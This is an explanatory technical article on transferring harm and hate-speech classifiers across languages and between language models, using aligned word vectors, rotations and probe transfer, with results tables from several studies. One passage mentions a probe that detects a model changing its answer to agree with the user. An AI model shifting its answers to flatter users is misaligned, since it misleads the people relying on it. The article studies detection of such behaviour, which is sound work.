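Sannigrahi and Read (2022), in *Isomorphic Cross-lingual Embeddings for Low-Resource Languages*, try to get the benefit of joint training without translations into the low-resource language. They connect Nepali with English through Hindi, which is related to Nepali and has 1.5 million sentence pairs with English. They map Nepali onto Hindi without a word list, train Hindi and English jointly, and then map the resulting Nepali and English vectors onto each other.

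Averaged over five languages, this raised the share of correct translations from 54.8% with VecMap alone to 58.6%. An earlier method that also uses a related language averaged 57.8% and did slightly better on Nepali and Gujarati. The choice of helper language matters more than the choice between these methods:

| Language | VecMap alone | With the best helper | With other helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
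| Nepali | 52.3 | 58.4 (Hindi) | 42.3 (Gujarati), 30.5 (Estonian) |
| Finnish | 61.9 | 65.2 (Estonian) | 54.3 (Hungarian), 38.1 (Hindi) |
| Romanian | 61.6 | 64.5 (Italian) | 61.3 (French), 42.6 (German) |
| Gujarati | 45.4 | 48.4 (Hindi) | 32.3 (Tamil), 29.6 (French) |
| Hungarian | 53.2 | 56.3 (Finnish) | 55.3 (Estonian), 36.7 (French) |

The best helper language raises accuracy by 3 to 6 points, while a poor one can lower it by more than 20. Some languages have no suitable helper, and Basque has no known relatives. The VecMap scores in this comparison come from runs without a word list. A few hundred translated words might have raised accuracy just as much, and would be far easier to get than 1.5 million sentence pairs.

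## What happens to a classifier when it is moved through the map

Even the repaired maps for low-resource languages put many words in the wrong place. Whether that ruins a harm classifier depends on how much a misplaced word changes its score. For a linear classifier, a few lines of algebra give most of the answer.

### Moving the text or moving the classifier

A linear classifier gives an English vector y the score w·y + b. To score a text in another language, the engineer maps its vector x into the English space and computes w·(Wx) + b. Written as a product of matrices, w·(Wx) is wᵀWx, which is also (Wᵀw)ᵀx. Therefore

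w·(Wx) + b = (Wᵀw)·x + b

Both sides give the same score. The left side moves the text into the English space, while the right side leaves the text where it is and moves the classifier, whose new weights are Wᵀw.

In the earlier quarter-turn example, w was (3, 1), b was −1 and W was [[0, 1], [−1, 0]], so Wᵀw = (−1, 3). The translated threat at (−0.2, 0.9) then scores 0.2 + 2.7 − 1 = 1.9, the same as before, even though its vector has not been mapped.

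The engineer can compute Wᵀw once and run the filter without the map. Centring the vectors changes only the constant b. If m is the other language's average vector and n is the English one, the mapped vector is W(x − m) + n, and b becomes b + w·n − (Wᵀw)·m. For a neural network whose first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A, the engineer can replace A with AW, since A(Wx) = (AW)x.

By the same algebra, an error in the rotation tilts the classifier's weights in the same way for every text, so the error doesn't average out over a longer message.

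### From mapping errors to wrong scores

Let y be the vector of the English translation. The error in the score is w·(Wx) − w·y, or w·(Wx − y), and a dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths:

|w·(Wx) − w·y| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖Wx − y‖

Combined with the Procrustes bound, this limits the average error in the scores, though far too loosely to be useful for real languages.

If w = (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1, and b = −0.5, a text whose mapped vector equals w scores 0.64 + 0.36 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the rotation is wrong by an angle θ, the score becomes cos θ − 0.5. An error of 18°, which one bad dictionary entry caused in the earlier example, lowers the score to 0.45, and an error of 45° lowers it to 0.21. The score reaches zero at 60°, and beyond that the classifier misses the text.

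A tolerance of 60° is the best case, because it applies to a vector that points exactly along w, and no other vector of length 1 scores higher. The vector of a real text also reflects its subject and style. If a harmful text's vector has a dot product of 0.6 with w, it scores only 0.1 and lies 53° from w, so an error of 7° away from w is enough to make the classifier miss it. A harmless text with a dot product of 0.4 lies 66° from w, and an error of 7° towards w gets it flagged.

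Actual errors are much larger than 7°. Under the best English–Italian map in the VecMap experiments, the average cosine between true translations was 0.58, which corresponds to an angle of about 54°. Much of that error is sideways, in directions that the classifier doesn't use. To separate the parts, write a mapped vector of length 1 as

Wx = c·y + √(1 − c²)·u

where c is its cosine with the correct English vector y, and u is a vector of length 1 at right angles to y. The score is then

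c(w·y) + √(1 − c²)(w·u) + b

If the errors point in random directions, w·u is typically about 0.06 in 300 dimensions, so the middle term adds noise of around 0.05. The first term does more damage because it multiplies every w·y by 0.58. The score of the harmful text with w·y = 0.6 drops from 0.1 to about −0.15, so the filter misses it. The score of a harmless text with w·y = 0.3 drops from −0.2 to about −0.33. The harmful text still scores higher, so a lower threshold would catch it.

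Averaging the vectors of many words reduces the noise but not the shrinkage. Errors that favour a direction are worse, because changing the classifier's threshold cannot correct a map that is consistently wrong for slurs and threats.

### What averaging loses and what word order adds

A filter that averages word vectors has weaknesses even before anyone moves it. If one threatening word scores 0.5 and nine harmless words score −0.1 each, the message scores (0.5 − 0.9)/10 = −0.04, and the filter misses the threat. Each word also has only one vector, which mixes all its meanings, so "kill" contributes the same amount to the score whether the message is about killing a person or a computer process.

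In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) trained an English toxicity classifier on how often words and word pairs occur. Its AUROC was 0.90 on an ordinary test, but 0.71 when the toxic and harmless texts used similar vocabulary. A classifier built on a language model's internal vectors fell less, from 0.95 to 0.85. An averaged-vector filter is related to the word-frequency classifier, and will probably also do worse on hard negatives, which are harmless texts worded like harmful ones.

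Feeding the mapped vectors to a neural network in order avoids these losses but creates a different problem. The network was trained on English sentences, so it is fitted to English word order, and rotating the word vectors doesn't change the order of the words. Atrio, Badia and Barnes (2019), in *On the Effect of Word Order on Cross-lingual Sentiment Analysis*, measured the effect on hotel reviews. They trained classifiers on 1,731 English sentences and tested them on 1,472 Spanish and 1,149 Catalan ones, whose vectors they had rotated into the English space.

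One classifier averaged the word vectors. Another, a convolutional network, used runs of three to five words, and the third, a recurrent network, processed the whole sentence in both directions. The table gives the average F1 score for positive and negative reviews with the words in their original order, rearranged to resemble English word order, and shuffled.

| Language | Classifier | Original order | English-like order | Shuffled |
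|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Averaged vectors | 66.6 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| Spanish | Convolutional | 60.0 | 60.1 | 58.8 |
| Spanish | Recurrent | 64.9 | 65.1 | 63.9 |
| Catalan | Averaged vectors | 68.2 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| Catalan | Convolutional | 61.9 | 62.6 | 60.8 |
| Catalan | Recurrent | 64.0 | 65.6 | 63.3 |

The averaged vectors did best in both languages. When the task also required telling strong from mild sentiment, the convolutional network did slightly better in Spanish, and both networks were about 4 points ahead in Catalan.

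Rearranging the words helped the networks a little in every comparison, but usually by less than the variation between training runs. The individual mistakes are easier to interpret. For example, the recurrent network labelled "hotel perfecto" negative but "perfecto hotel" positive, because English puts the adjective before the noun.

Shuffling the words lowered the networks' scores by about 1 point on average, compared with 1.6 to 3 points when Atrio and colleagues trained and tested networks within one language. They conclude that noise from the mapping makes word order harder to use. Spanish and Catalan are close to English in word order, so a network would probably struggle more with a language such as Amharic, which puts the verb last. Averaging looks like the better choice for a first filter in a low-resource language.

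The averaged classifier scored 4 points higher on Spanish reviews and 6 points higher on Catalan ones when Google translated them into English first. These gaps roughly measure what the mapping lost, though the Spanish and Catalan vectors, which came from Wikipedia, may account for part of them.

Atrio and colleagues fitted the rotations on anchors well suited to the task, translated lists of more than 5,000 positive and negative words. When they removed these words from the test sentences, the averaged classifier lost only 3 points in Spanish and 5 in Catalan. The rotations had therefore also carried over sentiment for words outside the lists, which is encouraging for a harm filter whose word list covers only some of the relevant slang.

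### Why dictionary accuracy is a poor guide

The result of bilingual lexicon induction depends on every direction in the space, whereas a linear classifier uses only one.

With w = (0.8, 0.6), an error of 0.3 in the direction (−0.6, 0.8) leaves the score unchanged, because that direction is at right angles to w, while an error of 0.3 along w changes the score by 0.3. Either error could make the wrong word the nearest neighbour, and the dictionary test would count both as the same mistake.

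A filter can still be usable when the map mistranslates most words, as long as the wrong translations fall on the same side of the classifier's boundary as the correct ones, as when the Yoruba map sent "sea" to "water". But it can fail if the map gets only a few important words wrong. Opposites such as "love" and "hate" appear near many of the same words, so their vectors can be close, and a small error in the map might swap them.

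Lee and Kondor prove a general version of this point. If two models can express the same set of concepts through linear classifiers, an invertible linear map connects the directions that at least one classifier uses in each model, whatever the rest of the two spaces looks like. When they added as many as 56 dimensions of irrelevant variation to each space in a simulation, the classifiers they moved were still about 99% accurate.

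Researchers have long compared maps mainly by dictionary accuracy. Ruder and colleagues distinguish intrinsic tests, which examine the vectors themselves, from tests on an application. *The Limitations of Cross-language Word Embeddings Evaluation* (2018) stated that it was still unknown whether a model's results on one kind of test predict its results on another.

Glavaš and colleagues proposed a more direct test in 2019, which *Beyond Offline Mapping* (2020) adopted. The researcher trains a classifier on fixed English word vectors to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then replaces those vectors with another language's aligned vectors. Moving a harm filter into another language requires the same swap. *Beyond Offline Mapping* excluded VecMap from this test because VecMap also changes the English vectors, so every language pair would have needed its own classifier.

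The film-genre experiment by Maystre and colleagues gives some direct evidence. A rotation beat an unrestricted linear map, even though the unrestricted map always fits its anchors at least as closely. Two studies from 2026 examine the question in much more detail, using language models instead of word vectors.

### Moving probes with neutral sentences

When a developer replaces a language model, a probe trained on the old model's internal vectors stops working because the new model's vectors have different axes. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) tried to move probes to a new model without new labels. They used six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, which gave 30 combinations of old and new model.

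For each combination, they ran the same 600 sentences through both models and fitted a rotation between the resulting vectors. The sentences came from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, and were not specifically about harm. The two models often had different numbers of dimensions, so the fit used a version of Procrustes that allows this.

The simplest probe did best. Its w is the average vector of the harmful texts minus the average vector of the harmless ones. The table compares its median AUROCs over the first 12 combinations with those of logistic regression on four tasks. The second column shows results for a mean-difference probe trained directly on the new model.

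| Task | Trained on the new model | Moved mean-difference probe | Moved logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or harmless requests (hh-rlhf) | 0.980 | 0.978 | 0.978 |
| Unsafe prompts or safe ones resembling them (XSTest) | 0.976 | 0.970 | 0.911 |
| True or false statements (TruthfulQA) | 0.873 | 0.824 | 0.802 |
| Hard or easy mathematics problems (MATH-500) | 0.787 | 0.776 | 0.705 |

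Since chance is an AUROC of 0.5, Alpman and Altun report how much of the AUROC above 0.5 remains after the move. For XSTest this is 0.470/0.476, or about 99%. The moved mean-difference probes kept 94% to 99.5% on the tasks whose labels describe the prompt, and 86% on TruthfulQA.

Logistic regression lost more because it can put large weights on directions in which the texts vary little, and those directions matched worst between models. Tuning it for accuracy on the old model made this worse. An engineer building an English harm classifier to move to another language should therefore try the mean difference, even if another method scores higher in English. But moved logistic regression did better on one test of prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model) from a different source than the training data, scoring 0.835 against 0.781 for the mean difference.

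**A closer fit, but worse transfer.** The more flexible maps matched the anchors better and moved the probes less well. These figures cover all 30 combinations, with the AUROC averaged over the four tasks:

| Map | Average cosine on unused anchors (20,000 sentences) | AUROC, 600 sentences | AUROC, 20,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.65 | 0.882 | 0.891 |
| Rotation plus a neural network | 0.77 | 0.868 | 0.868 |
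| Ridge regression | 0.80 | 0.867 | 0.870 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.81 | 0.856 | 0.875 |
| Neural network alone | 0.79 | 0.842 | 0.849 |

With 600 sentences, whitening the vectors before rotating them also raised the average cosine from 0.60 to 0.68 but lowered the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.85. Some of the more accurate dictionary methods include this step.

Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, shows why a better fit can do harm. When the two spaces correspond well, it scales each direction by roughly v/(v + λ), where v is the variance of the anchors in that direction and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, a direction with variance 9 keeps 90% of its length, and one with variance 0.1 keeps 9%. This shrinkage adds little error on the anchors, because they hardly vary in the second direction. But if the harm direction is (0.6, 0.8), with most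 of its weight on that second direction, it becomes about (0.54, 0.07), which is about 45° off from the correct direction.

The real maps behaved much like this. A quarter of the directions contained 97% of the variation in the neutral sentences, but 20% of the TruthfulQA probe and 40% of the mathematics probe lay outside that quarter. Ridge regression kept 88% of the length in that quarter and only 12% in the quarter where the sentences varied least, whereas a rotation keeps all of the length in every direction.

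The angle between two probes can also be misleading. On MATH-500, the moved probe had a cosine of about 0.13 with one trained on the new model, which puts them about 83° apart, yet the moved probe kept about 95% of its above-chance AUROC. In the example with w = (0.8, 0.6), an 83° tilt would have badly hurt the classifier's performance. The difference is probably because texts vary much more in some directions than in others. If every text had the same second coordinate, the weights (1, 0) and (0.13, 0.99) would rank all texts identically, although their cosine is 0.13.

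Alpman and Altun also tested whether probes transfer better when more of their weight lies in the directions that the anchors span. The correlation was about zero, so this measure does not give engineers a way to check transfer without labels.

A correct map can't help if the correct label differs between the two models. One probe predicted whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user. On prompts where the old and new models could be compared directly, its AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.80, and differences in the two models' behaviour accounted for 98% of the drop. A word that is an insult in one language and harmless in another would cause the same kind of failure.

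Moving the probes saved little labelling. A probe trained on the new model needed at most 4 labelled examples to match the moved one on XSTest, 19 on hh-rlhf, 21 on TruthfulQA and 57 on MATH-500. A classifier trained on word vectors from a small collection of text would probably need more, but an engineer who can get even a few dozen labelled texts should compare moving a classifier with training a new one.

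### When the anchors are film reviews

Lee and Kondor moved probes from one Qwen model to other Qwen models and to Mistral, another company's model. They ran the same texts through both models and used ridge regression to fit the map, but only for the directions their probes used. From Qwen to Mistral, AUROC fell only from 0.975 to 0.972 for sentiment and from 0.976 to 0.926 for toxicity, but from 0.974 to 0.669 for jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules).

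They then changed the anchor texts while moving probes to a smaller Qwen model:

| Anchor texts | Toxicity | Jailbreaking | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.596 | 0.523 | 0.966 |
| Messages to a chatbot, some of them toxic | 0.902 | 0.941 | 0.871 |
| All the collections together | 0.905 | 0.942 | 0.963 |

A map trained on film reviews transferred the sentiment probe almost perfectly but hardly transferred the safety probes at all. Lee and Kondor explain that the reviews don't produce the activity in the model that the toxicity probe detects, so the map can't learn how to translate that activity. The chatbot messages used for training didn't need labels, but they did have to include the relevant kind of text.

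Procrustes did poorly in this study. Its AUROC, averaged over five concepts, was 0.68 with 100 anchor texts and never rose above about 0.75, even with as many as 76,000. Ridge regression's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.86.

These results seem to be the opposite of Alpman and Altun's, largely because the anchors were different. Lee and Kondor took most of their anchors from the same collections as the test texts, so the anchors varied in the directions that the probes used, which should have made regression shrink those directions less. Regression also improved in Alpman and Altun's study when they used unlabelled texts similar to the test texts. A version of regression that predicts the old probe's score directly from the new model's vectors trailed the rotation by 0.034 with SQuAD sentences as anchors, but tied with it at 0.90 when the anchors resembled the test texts.

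But the choice of map doesn't explain why film reviews failed so badly, because ridge regression on 600 SQuAD sentences still gave an AUROC of 0.967 for harmful requests. The more likely reason is that film reviews cover only one subject, while SQuAD covers many, though the models and probes also differed. More varied text also helped in the prompt-injection test, where replacing SQuAD with a mixture of prose, code, dialogue and non-English text raised the mean-difference probe's score from 0.78 to 0.89.

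The studies may also have used different versions of Procrustes. Lee and Kondor say the method could not be applied in their simulation because the two spaces had different numbers of dimensions, but the version in the other study handles that case.

The two studies also differ on the value of labels. For toxicity, a probe trained on 500 labelled examples reached 0.90, while the moved probe reached 0.95 with none. But only about 7.5% of those examples were toxic, so the 500 included fewer than 40 toxic texts. The classes were much more balanced in the other study's tests. Moving a classifier saves more labelling where harmful texts are rare, as they are in most real traffic.

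For a low-resource language, the available anchors are usually general dictionary words, news or scripture. A rotation is safer with these anchors because it won't shrink directions they barely cover. The engineer should still add translated insults, threats and ordinary chat, since the results with film reviews show how badly a narrow set of anchors can fail.

### Two models are easier than two languages

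Both studies gave the same text to two models, so every anchor was a perfect match. A word and its translation match only roughly, and some words have no close counterpart. The models had also learned from enormous amounts of text, much of it probably the same. Even two sets of English word vectors align poorly when one comes from too little text, so these results are roughly an upper limit on what to expect for a low-resource language.

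In their one test in another language, Alpman and Altun trained probes to detect prompt injection in English, moved them to a different model, and tested them on Turkish prompts. The median AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.98 when the probes stayed in their original model.

The Turkish prompts were machine translations by Gemma 3, an earlier relative of two of the tested models, so they may have been easier than prompts written by Turkish speakers. More importantly, the rotation connected two models that could both already process English and Turkish, so the test did not involve aligning a Turkish space with an English one. A classifier built on a small multilingual sentence encoder scored 0.97 on the same prompts without any map.

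## Results for hate-speech classifiers moved with aligned word vectors

Researchers have tested the proposal directly by training hate-speech classifiers on one language's word vectors and running them on another's. Most of these tests date from around 2020, before multilingual encoders and then large language models became standard in the field. The results are much weaker than those for probes moved between language models, even though the languages tested all have plenty of text.

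### Vectors trained on hateful tweets

Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2021), in *Cross-lingual hate speech detection based on multilingual domain-specific word embeddings*, suspected that general-purpose vectors miss how people use words in hateful posts. They collected 30 million English tweets and 10 million each in Spanish and Italian by searching for abusive terms, then trained word2vec on each language separately. They took their anchors from HurtLex, a multilingual lexicon of abusive words. They aligned the languages with canonical correlation analysis, so their results don't show how well a Procrustes rotation would work.

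They compared these vectors with three general-purpose alternatives: the aligned word vectors published with MUSE, the sentence encoder LASER, and multilingual BERT (mBERT), an encoder trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages. The table gives F-scores out of 100 for classifiers trained in one language and tested in another. The last column compares the hate-specific vectors with the best of the three alternatives.

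| Trained on | Tested on | MUSE | LASER | mBERT | Hate-specific | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Spanish | 50.73 | 52.25 | 56.80 | 60.64 | +3.84 |
| Italian | Spanish | 46.22 | 54.70 | 55.21 | 54.82 | −0.39 |
| English | Italian | 55.40 | 54.87 | 60.73 | 61.82 | +1.09 |
| Spanish | Italian | 53.81 | 55.09 | 62.24 | 58.38 | −3.86 |
| Spanish | English | 48.19 | 53.76 | 61.64 | 63.91 | +2.27 |
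| Italian | English | 43.29 | 51.68 | 56.80 | 58.04 | +1.24 |

Five of the six entries in the paper's column of differences don't match its scores. The first, for example, is +0.34 instead of +3.84, and the second is +0.20 although mBERT did better. The corrected differences agree with the paper's statement that the hate-specific vectors came first in four of the six tests.

The hate-specific vectors scored higher than MUSE every time, by 10 points on average. When the training and test languages were the same, MUSE scored 64.0 to 70.3 and the hate-specific vectors scored 69.4 to 73.6. Moving the classifier therefore lowered the score by 8 to 10 points with the hate-specific vectors, even from the better of the two source languages, and by 9 to 22 points with MUSE.

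It isn't clear how much of the improvement over MUSE came from the focus on hate. The new vectors were trained on tweets, like the test data, whereas the MUSE vectors were trained on Wikipedia. The two sets of vectors also used different dictionaries and alignment methods. Vectors trained on ordinary tweets might have done nearly as well, but Arango and colleagues didn't try them.

The scores are also somewhat optimistic. Arango and colleagues tried five kinds of neural network on the word vectors and reported the best one for each language pair. The best network varied by pair, and an engineer without labels couldn't have known which to choose. Some of the English and Spanish data also came from the same shared task on hate against immigrants and women, so the two sets were more alike than an engineer could usually expect.

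### Three other studies with MUSE

In *Addressing the Challenges of Cross-Lingual Hate Speech Detection*, Bigoulaeva, Hangya and colleagues (2022) got worse results between English and German. They trained classifiers on about 10,000 English sentences from Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum, and tested them on 3,532 German tweets, of which 773 were hateful. They trained the word vectors on news in each language and mapped them with MUSE.

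A convolutional network flagged 67% of the hateful tweets and 66% of the harmless ones, and a recurrent network flagged 11% and 13%, so both were close to random guessing. Their macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 for hateful and harmless tweets equally, were 40.1 and 48.3. A filter that never flagged anything would score 43.9. The paper concludes that training across languages is viable without target-language data, but these figures don't support that conclusion for word vectors.

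The paper also reports a macro-F1 of 50.5 for mBERT, but the precision and recall it gives are only possible if 34% of the test tweets count as hateful, instead of 22%. The share is 34% when insults and profanity also count as hate, so the team apparently graded mBERT against different labels.

The team then tried to improve the classifiers with unlabelled German tweets. They labelled each tweet by a vote of the three models, then trained each model further on those labels. The vote missed 573 of the 607 hateful tweets, and self-labelling can't help much when the classifiers detect so little hate to begin with. The further training mostly taught the models to classify hateful tweets as harmless. The recurrent network's score rose only from 48.3 to 48.8, and the convolutional network stopped flagging any tweets.

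The map may not be the only cause of the poor results. The vectors were trained on news published between 2007 and 2013, while the labelled English text came from a forum and the labelled German text from Twitter. The German test was also hard, since the convolutional network reached only 64.3 even when trained on German labels. But a low-resource language would probably have similar mismatches. The team also used 809 labelled German tweets to choose the training settings, which a project without labels in the target language could not do.

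*Deep Learning Models for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (Aluru, Mathew and colleagues, 2020) covered nine languages but tested MUSE only with training and test data in the same language. MUSE did worst in almost every case. With 256 labelled examples, for instance, MUSE vectors fed to a neural network scored 47.6 in German and 45.6 in Portuguese, while LASER with logistic regression scored 64.9 and 64.1. This comparison puts MUSE at a disadvantage, because a neural network usually needs more examples than logistic regression. Averaged MUSE vectors with logistic regression might have scored closer to LASER.

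For zero-shot transfer, Aluru and colleagues trained on eight languages and tested on the ninth, using only LASER and mBERT. LASER scored between 42 and 69. In Portuguese it reached 65.7 with no Portuguese training data, compared with 69.4 with all of the Portuguese training data. These results show that sentence vectors can transfer some hate-speech detection across languages, but the zero-shot tests did not include aligned word vectors.

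MUSE looks much better in Deshpande, Kumar and Farris (2022), *Highly Generalizable Models for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, where it beat LASER in all 11 languages. But the measure was weighted F1, which gives more weight to the more common class. MUSE scored 0.85 on Danish, where only 12% of the texts were hateful and a filter that never flagged anything would have scored about 0.82. The researchers also converted Arabic and Hindi to Latin letters before looking up the vectors. Since the MUSE vectors for Arabic are stored in Arabic script, many of the converted words probably had no vector.

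This study doesn't test zero-shot transfer either, because the target language was always in the training data. It does show whether adding labels from other languages helps. Training on all 11 languages instead of only the target language raised mBERT's score by 4 points on average but lowered MUSE's by about 1. If the aligned vectors had transferred hate-speech detection well between languages, the extra labels should have helped MUSE too.

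### No test in a truly low-resource language

No published study seems to have used aligned word vectors to move a harm classifier into a truly low-resource language. *Cross-lingual Offensive Language Detection*, a survey by Jiang and Zubiaga (2024), found datasets in 32 languages, with English making up about a quarter. The studies it describes as aligning separately trained vectors pair English with German, Hindi, Spanish or Italian. About four-fifths of the zero-shot studies instead used mBERT or XLM-R, a similar encoder trained on web text.

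Papers on hate speech often call a language low-resource when it lacks only hate-speech labels. Bigoulaeva and colleagues, for example, present German as a stand-in for such languages. In *Multilingual Offensive Language Identification for Low-resource Languages*, Ranasinghe and Zampieri (2021) tested multilingual encoders on Arabic, Bengali, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Spanish and Turkish.

MUSE's scores of 43 to 55 come from English, Spanish and Italian, which have large amounts of text and share many words and much of their grammar. A similar map would probably score lower for Yoruba, which did much worse than Spanish in the dictionary tests.

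### Abusive words that don't match across languages

Other failures come from differences in what people find abusive. *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection* (Nozza, 2021) trained mBERT on English tweets and tested it on Italian and Spanish ones, treating hate against immigrants and hate against women separately. The table gives macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Target of the hate | Tested on | Trained on English | Trained on the test language |
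|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | Italian | 0.590 | 0.777 |
| Immigrants | Spanish | 0.633 | 0.630 |
| Women | Italian | 0.449 | 0.808 |
| Women | Spanish | 0.546 | 0.839 |

The English-trained classifier worked as well as the Spanish-trained one for hate against immigrants, but both its scores for hate against women were far lower than those of classifiers trained on the test language. A single score for both kinds of hate would hide this difference. *Multilingual Auxiliary Tasks Training* (2022) counts a transfer as failed if the score falls by more than 25%. By that standard, four of Nozza's six transfers failed for hate against women.

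Swearing was the main cause of the errors. Italians use "porca puttana", literally "pig whore", as a general exclamation. All 276 test tweets containing it were harmless, but a classifier trained on other languages labelled every one as hateful. Of the 294 tweets with this or a similar exclamation, this classifier got 9 right, while one trained on Italian got 291 right. The same happened with the Spanish word "puta", which can be an insult to women or an exclamation of surprise.

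These expressions appeared in 29% of the Italian test tweets and 78% of the Spanish ones, partly because the datasets' creators had searched for such words. The expressions would cause fewer errors in ordinary traffic, but a filter that treats common swearing as misogyny would still annoy many people.

Nozza didn't test aligned word vectors, which could do better or worse. The vector for "puttana" reflects how the word is used in the training text, so training on casual tweets might place it near other exclamations. The word would rarely appear as an exclamation in encyclopedias or news. A lexicon that pairs it with "whore" would also push the map towards the literal meaning.

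General dictionaries contain few slurs. For one vulgar English word for the female genitals, Arango and colleagues found two Spanish translations in the dictionary supplied with MUSE and eleven in HurtLex. But some words in the longer list also have innocent everyday meanings, such as "conejo" ("rabbit") and "almeja" ("clam"). Using them as anchors trains the map to place a word for a rabbit next to an obscenity.

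Some slurs have no English equivalent, so even a complete dictionary couldn't supply a matching pair. The map still places such a slur in the English space, and the filter still scores it. Since a slur for a group often appears near the same words as the group's ordinary name, its vector may be close to that name's vector, and the filter could then treat the slur as harmless.

*Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (Jung, Cohen and Bergen, 2026) suggests a way to find these words. It compares Korean and English emotion words, some of which have no single-word translation. In at least 94% of the embedding spaces tested, words without a single-word translation were less similar to their nearest neighbour in the other language than words with one. A classifier based on these similarities caught 18 of 19 such Korean words and 26 of 27 English ones, with some false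 alarms.

An engineer could use the same measure to list words for a speaker to check, though nobody seems to have tried it on slurs. In Jung and colleagues' tests, the method worked better without a Procrustes map than with one. Their vectors came from language models trained on both languages and so already shared a space, and the team had fewer than 200 word pairs to fit a rotation in at least 256 dimensions. Separately trained word vectors would need the map.

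Word2vec has no vector for a spelling that wasn't in its training data. If someone replaces a letter in a slur with a number, the software has to skip the word and score the rest of the message. In the earlier example of one threatening word among nine harmless ones, the average would then be −0.1, the same as for a message with no threatening words. FastText's word fragments help only if the disguised spelling shares enough of them with the usual one.

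Messages that mix languages are even harder to classify, because the software must identify each word's language before it can choose a vector. For example, "die" is one of the most common German words and means "the", but software that used the English vector would treat it as a reference to death. About 15% of the datasets in Jiang and Zubiaga's survey contain mixed-language text. One solution is to treat the mixture as its own language. Arango and colleagues mention a study that trained vectors directly on tweets mixing Hindi and English.

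Hate speech targets different groups in different countries. Arango and colleagues point out that part of their English data reflects hate in the United States, in both its targets and its vocabulary. A classifier trained on this data may have learned little about groups that are mainly targeted elsewhere.

Larger models have the same difficulty. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on hate speech in each of 14 languages and tested every version on all 14. The English-trained version scored 78 in French, 74 in Spanish and 69 in German, while versions trained on those languages scored 94, 90 and 90.

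Bokaei and colleagues examined individual errors and found that explicit abuse transferred best. A version of the classifier trained on Spanish caught crude Chinese insults against feminists but did poorly on a post blaming the Yang family for ruining a Tang emperor's reputation, a historical allusion used against women. A version trained on Korean did much better on such posts.

English may therefore be a poor source language for some filters. A filter trained on Indonesian scored 79 on Persian, almost as high as the 80 for one trained on Persian itself. Across all language pairs, scores tended to be higher when the languages were more similar, with a correlation of 0.46. Bokaei and colleagues suggest that shared culture also matters, but they didn't measure it, and the datasets differed in how explicit their hate speech was.

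### When "migranti" means "illegals"

Arango and colleagues looked up the nearest neighbours of some group names in their hate-specific space. The closest English word to the Italian "migranti" (migrants) was "illegals", whereas in the MUSE space it was "migrants". They see this as evidence that their vectors capture how people use the word in hateful posts.

That could help detection because, if Italian tweets with hostile claims about "migranti" resemble English ones about "illegals", the filter can recognise them even when they contain no slur. The hate-specific vectors scored 6 points higher than MUSE when Arango and colleagues moved a classifier from English to Italian.

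But Italian news reports also ordinarily use the word "migranti". Suppose an averaging filter gives "migrants" a score of 0.1, "illegals" 0.5 and every other word in a ten-word news sentence −0.05. If "migranti" is correctly translated as "migrants", the sentence scores (0.1 − 0.45)/10 = −0.035, and the filter lets it through. If it is mistranslated as "illegals", the sentence scores (0.5 − 0.45)/10 = 0.005, and the filter flags it. The filter would then flag people writing about migration, including migrants themselves, more often.

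This bias arises because the team collected tweets by searching for abusive terms, so their collection probably contains few neutral mentions of migrants. The resulting vector reflects how hostile people use the word, and the filter uses that vector to classify everyone's posts.

The neighbour may also be a mistranslation. In the same space, the closest Spanish word to "migranti" was "palestinos" (Palestinians), and the closest English word to the Spanish "gitano" (Roma) was "portuguese". These look more like mapping errors than evidence of how hate speech uses the words. The anchors all came from a lexicon of abusive words, so they provided little information about where ordinary group names belong. Arango and colleagues chose not to run a dictionary test, arguing that literal translations are the wrong standard for hate speech. Without that test, it is hard to tell whether an unexpected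 neighbour reflects a meaningful shift or a poor alignment.

The F-scores can't settle this, because they don't separate harmless tweets that mention migrants from other harmless tweets. An Italian speaker could write a few dozen neutral sentences about different groups and count how many the filter flags with each set of vectors. Until then, "illegals" is better treated as a warning of bias than as a success.

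### What hate-specific resources cost

Arango and colleagues argue that their method would work for any language with a list of hateful words, since it needs no labelled texts. The improvement over MUSE suggests that social media text and a dictionary of slurs are useful, but both are hard to get for a low-resource language.

Training the Spanish and Italian vectors took 10 million tweets each. Even at ten words per tweet, that is 100 million words, more than 75 times the size of the Yoruba Wikipedia. Many languages don't have that much public writing of any kind, let alone posts containing known slurs. Searching for known slurs also tends to miss newer slang and insults that use ordinary words.

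The lexicon needs a fluent speaker to check which words are abusive, how abusive they are, and which also have innocent meanings. That speaker could label tweets instead. When Nozza added 25 tweets, 1% of the Italian training set, to the English and Spanish data, the score for hate against women rose from 0.440 to 0.660. For Spanish, about 29 tweets raised it from 0.603 to 0.702. *ANDES at SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020) reports that a Danish classifier worked reasonably well after about a hundred labelled examples.

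These results come from mBERT, which had already been trained on plenty of Italian, Spanish and Danish text. A classifier built on weak word vectors might gain less from so few labels. The results still support the advice in *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages* (2022) to collect and label texts in the target language. A speaker with a day to spare would probably help more by labelling a hundred messages than by extending a list of slurs.

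If the project does use word vectors, adding the slurs to a general dictionary and mixing everyday conversation into the abusive text might keep much of the improvement with fewer false alarms. None of these studies tested this.

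## Whether an English harm probe works on low-resource prompts inside a language model

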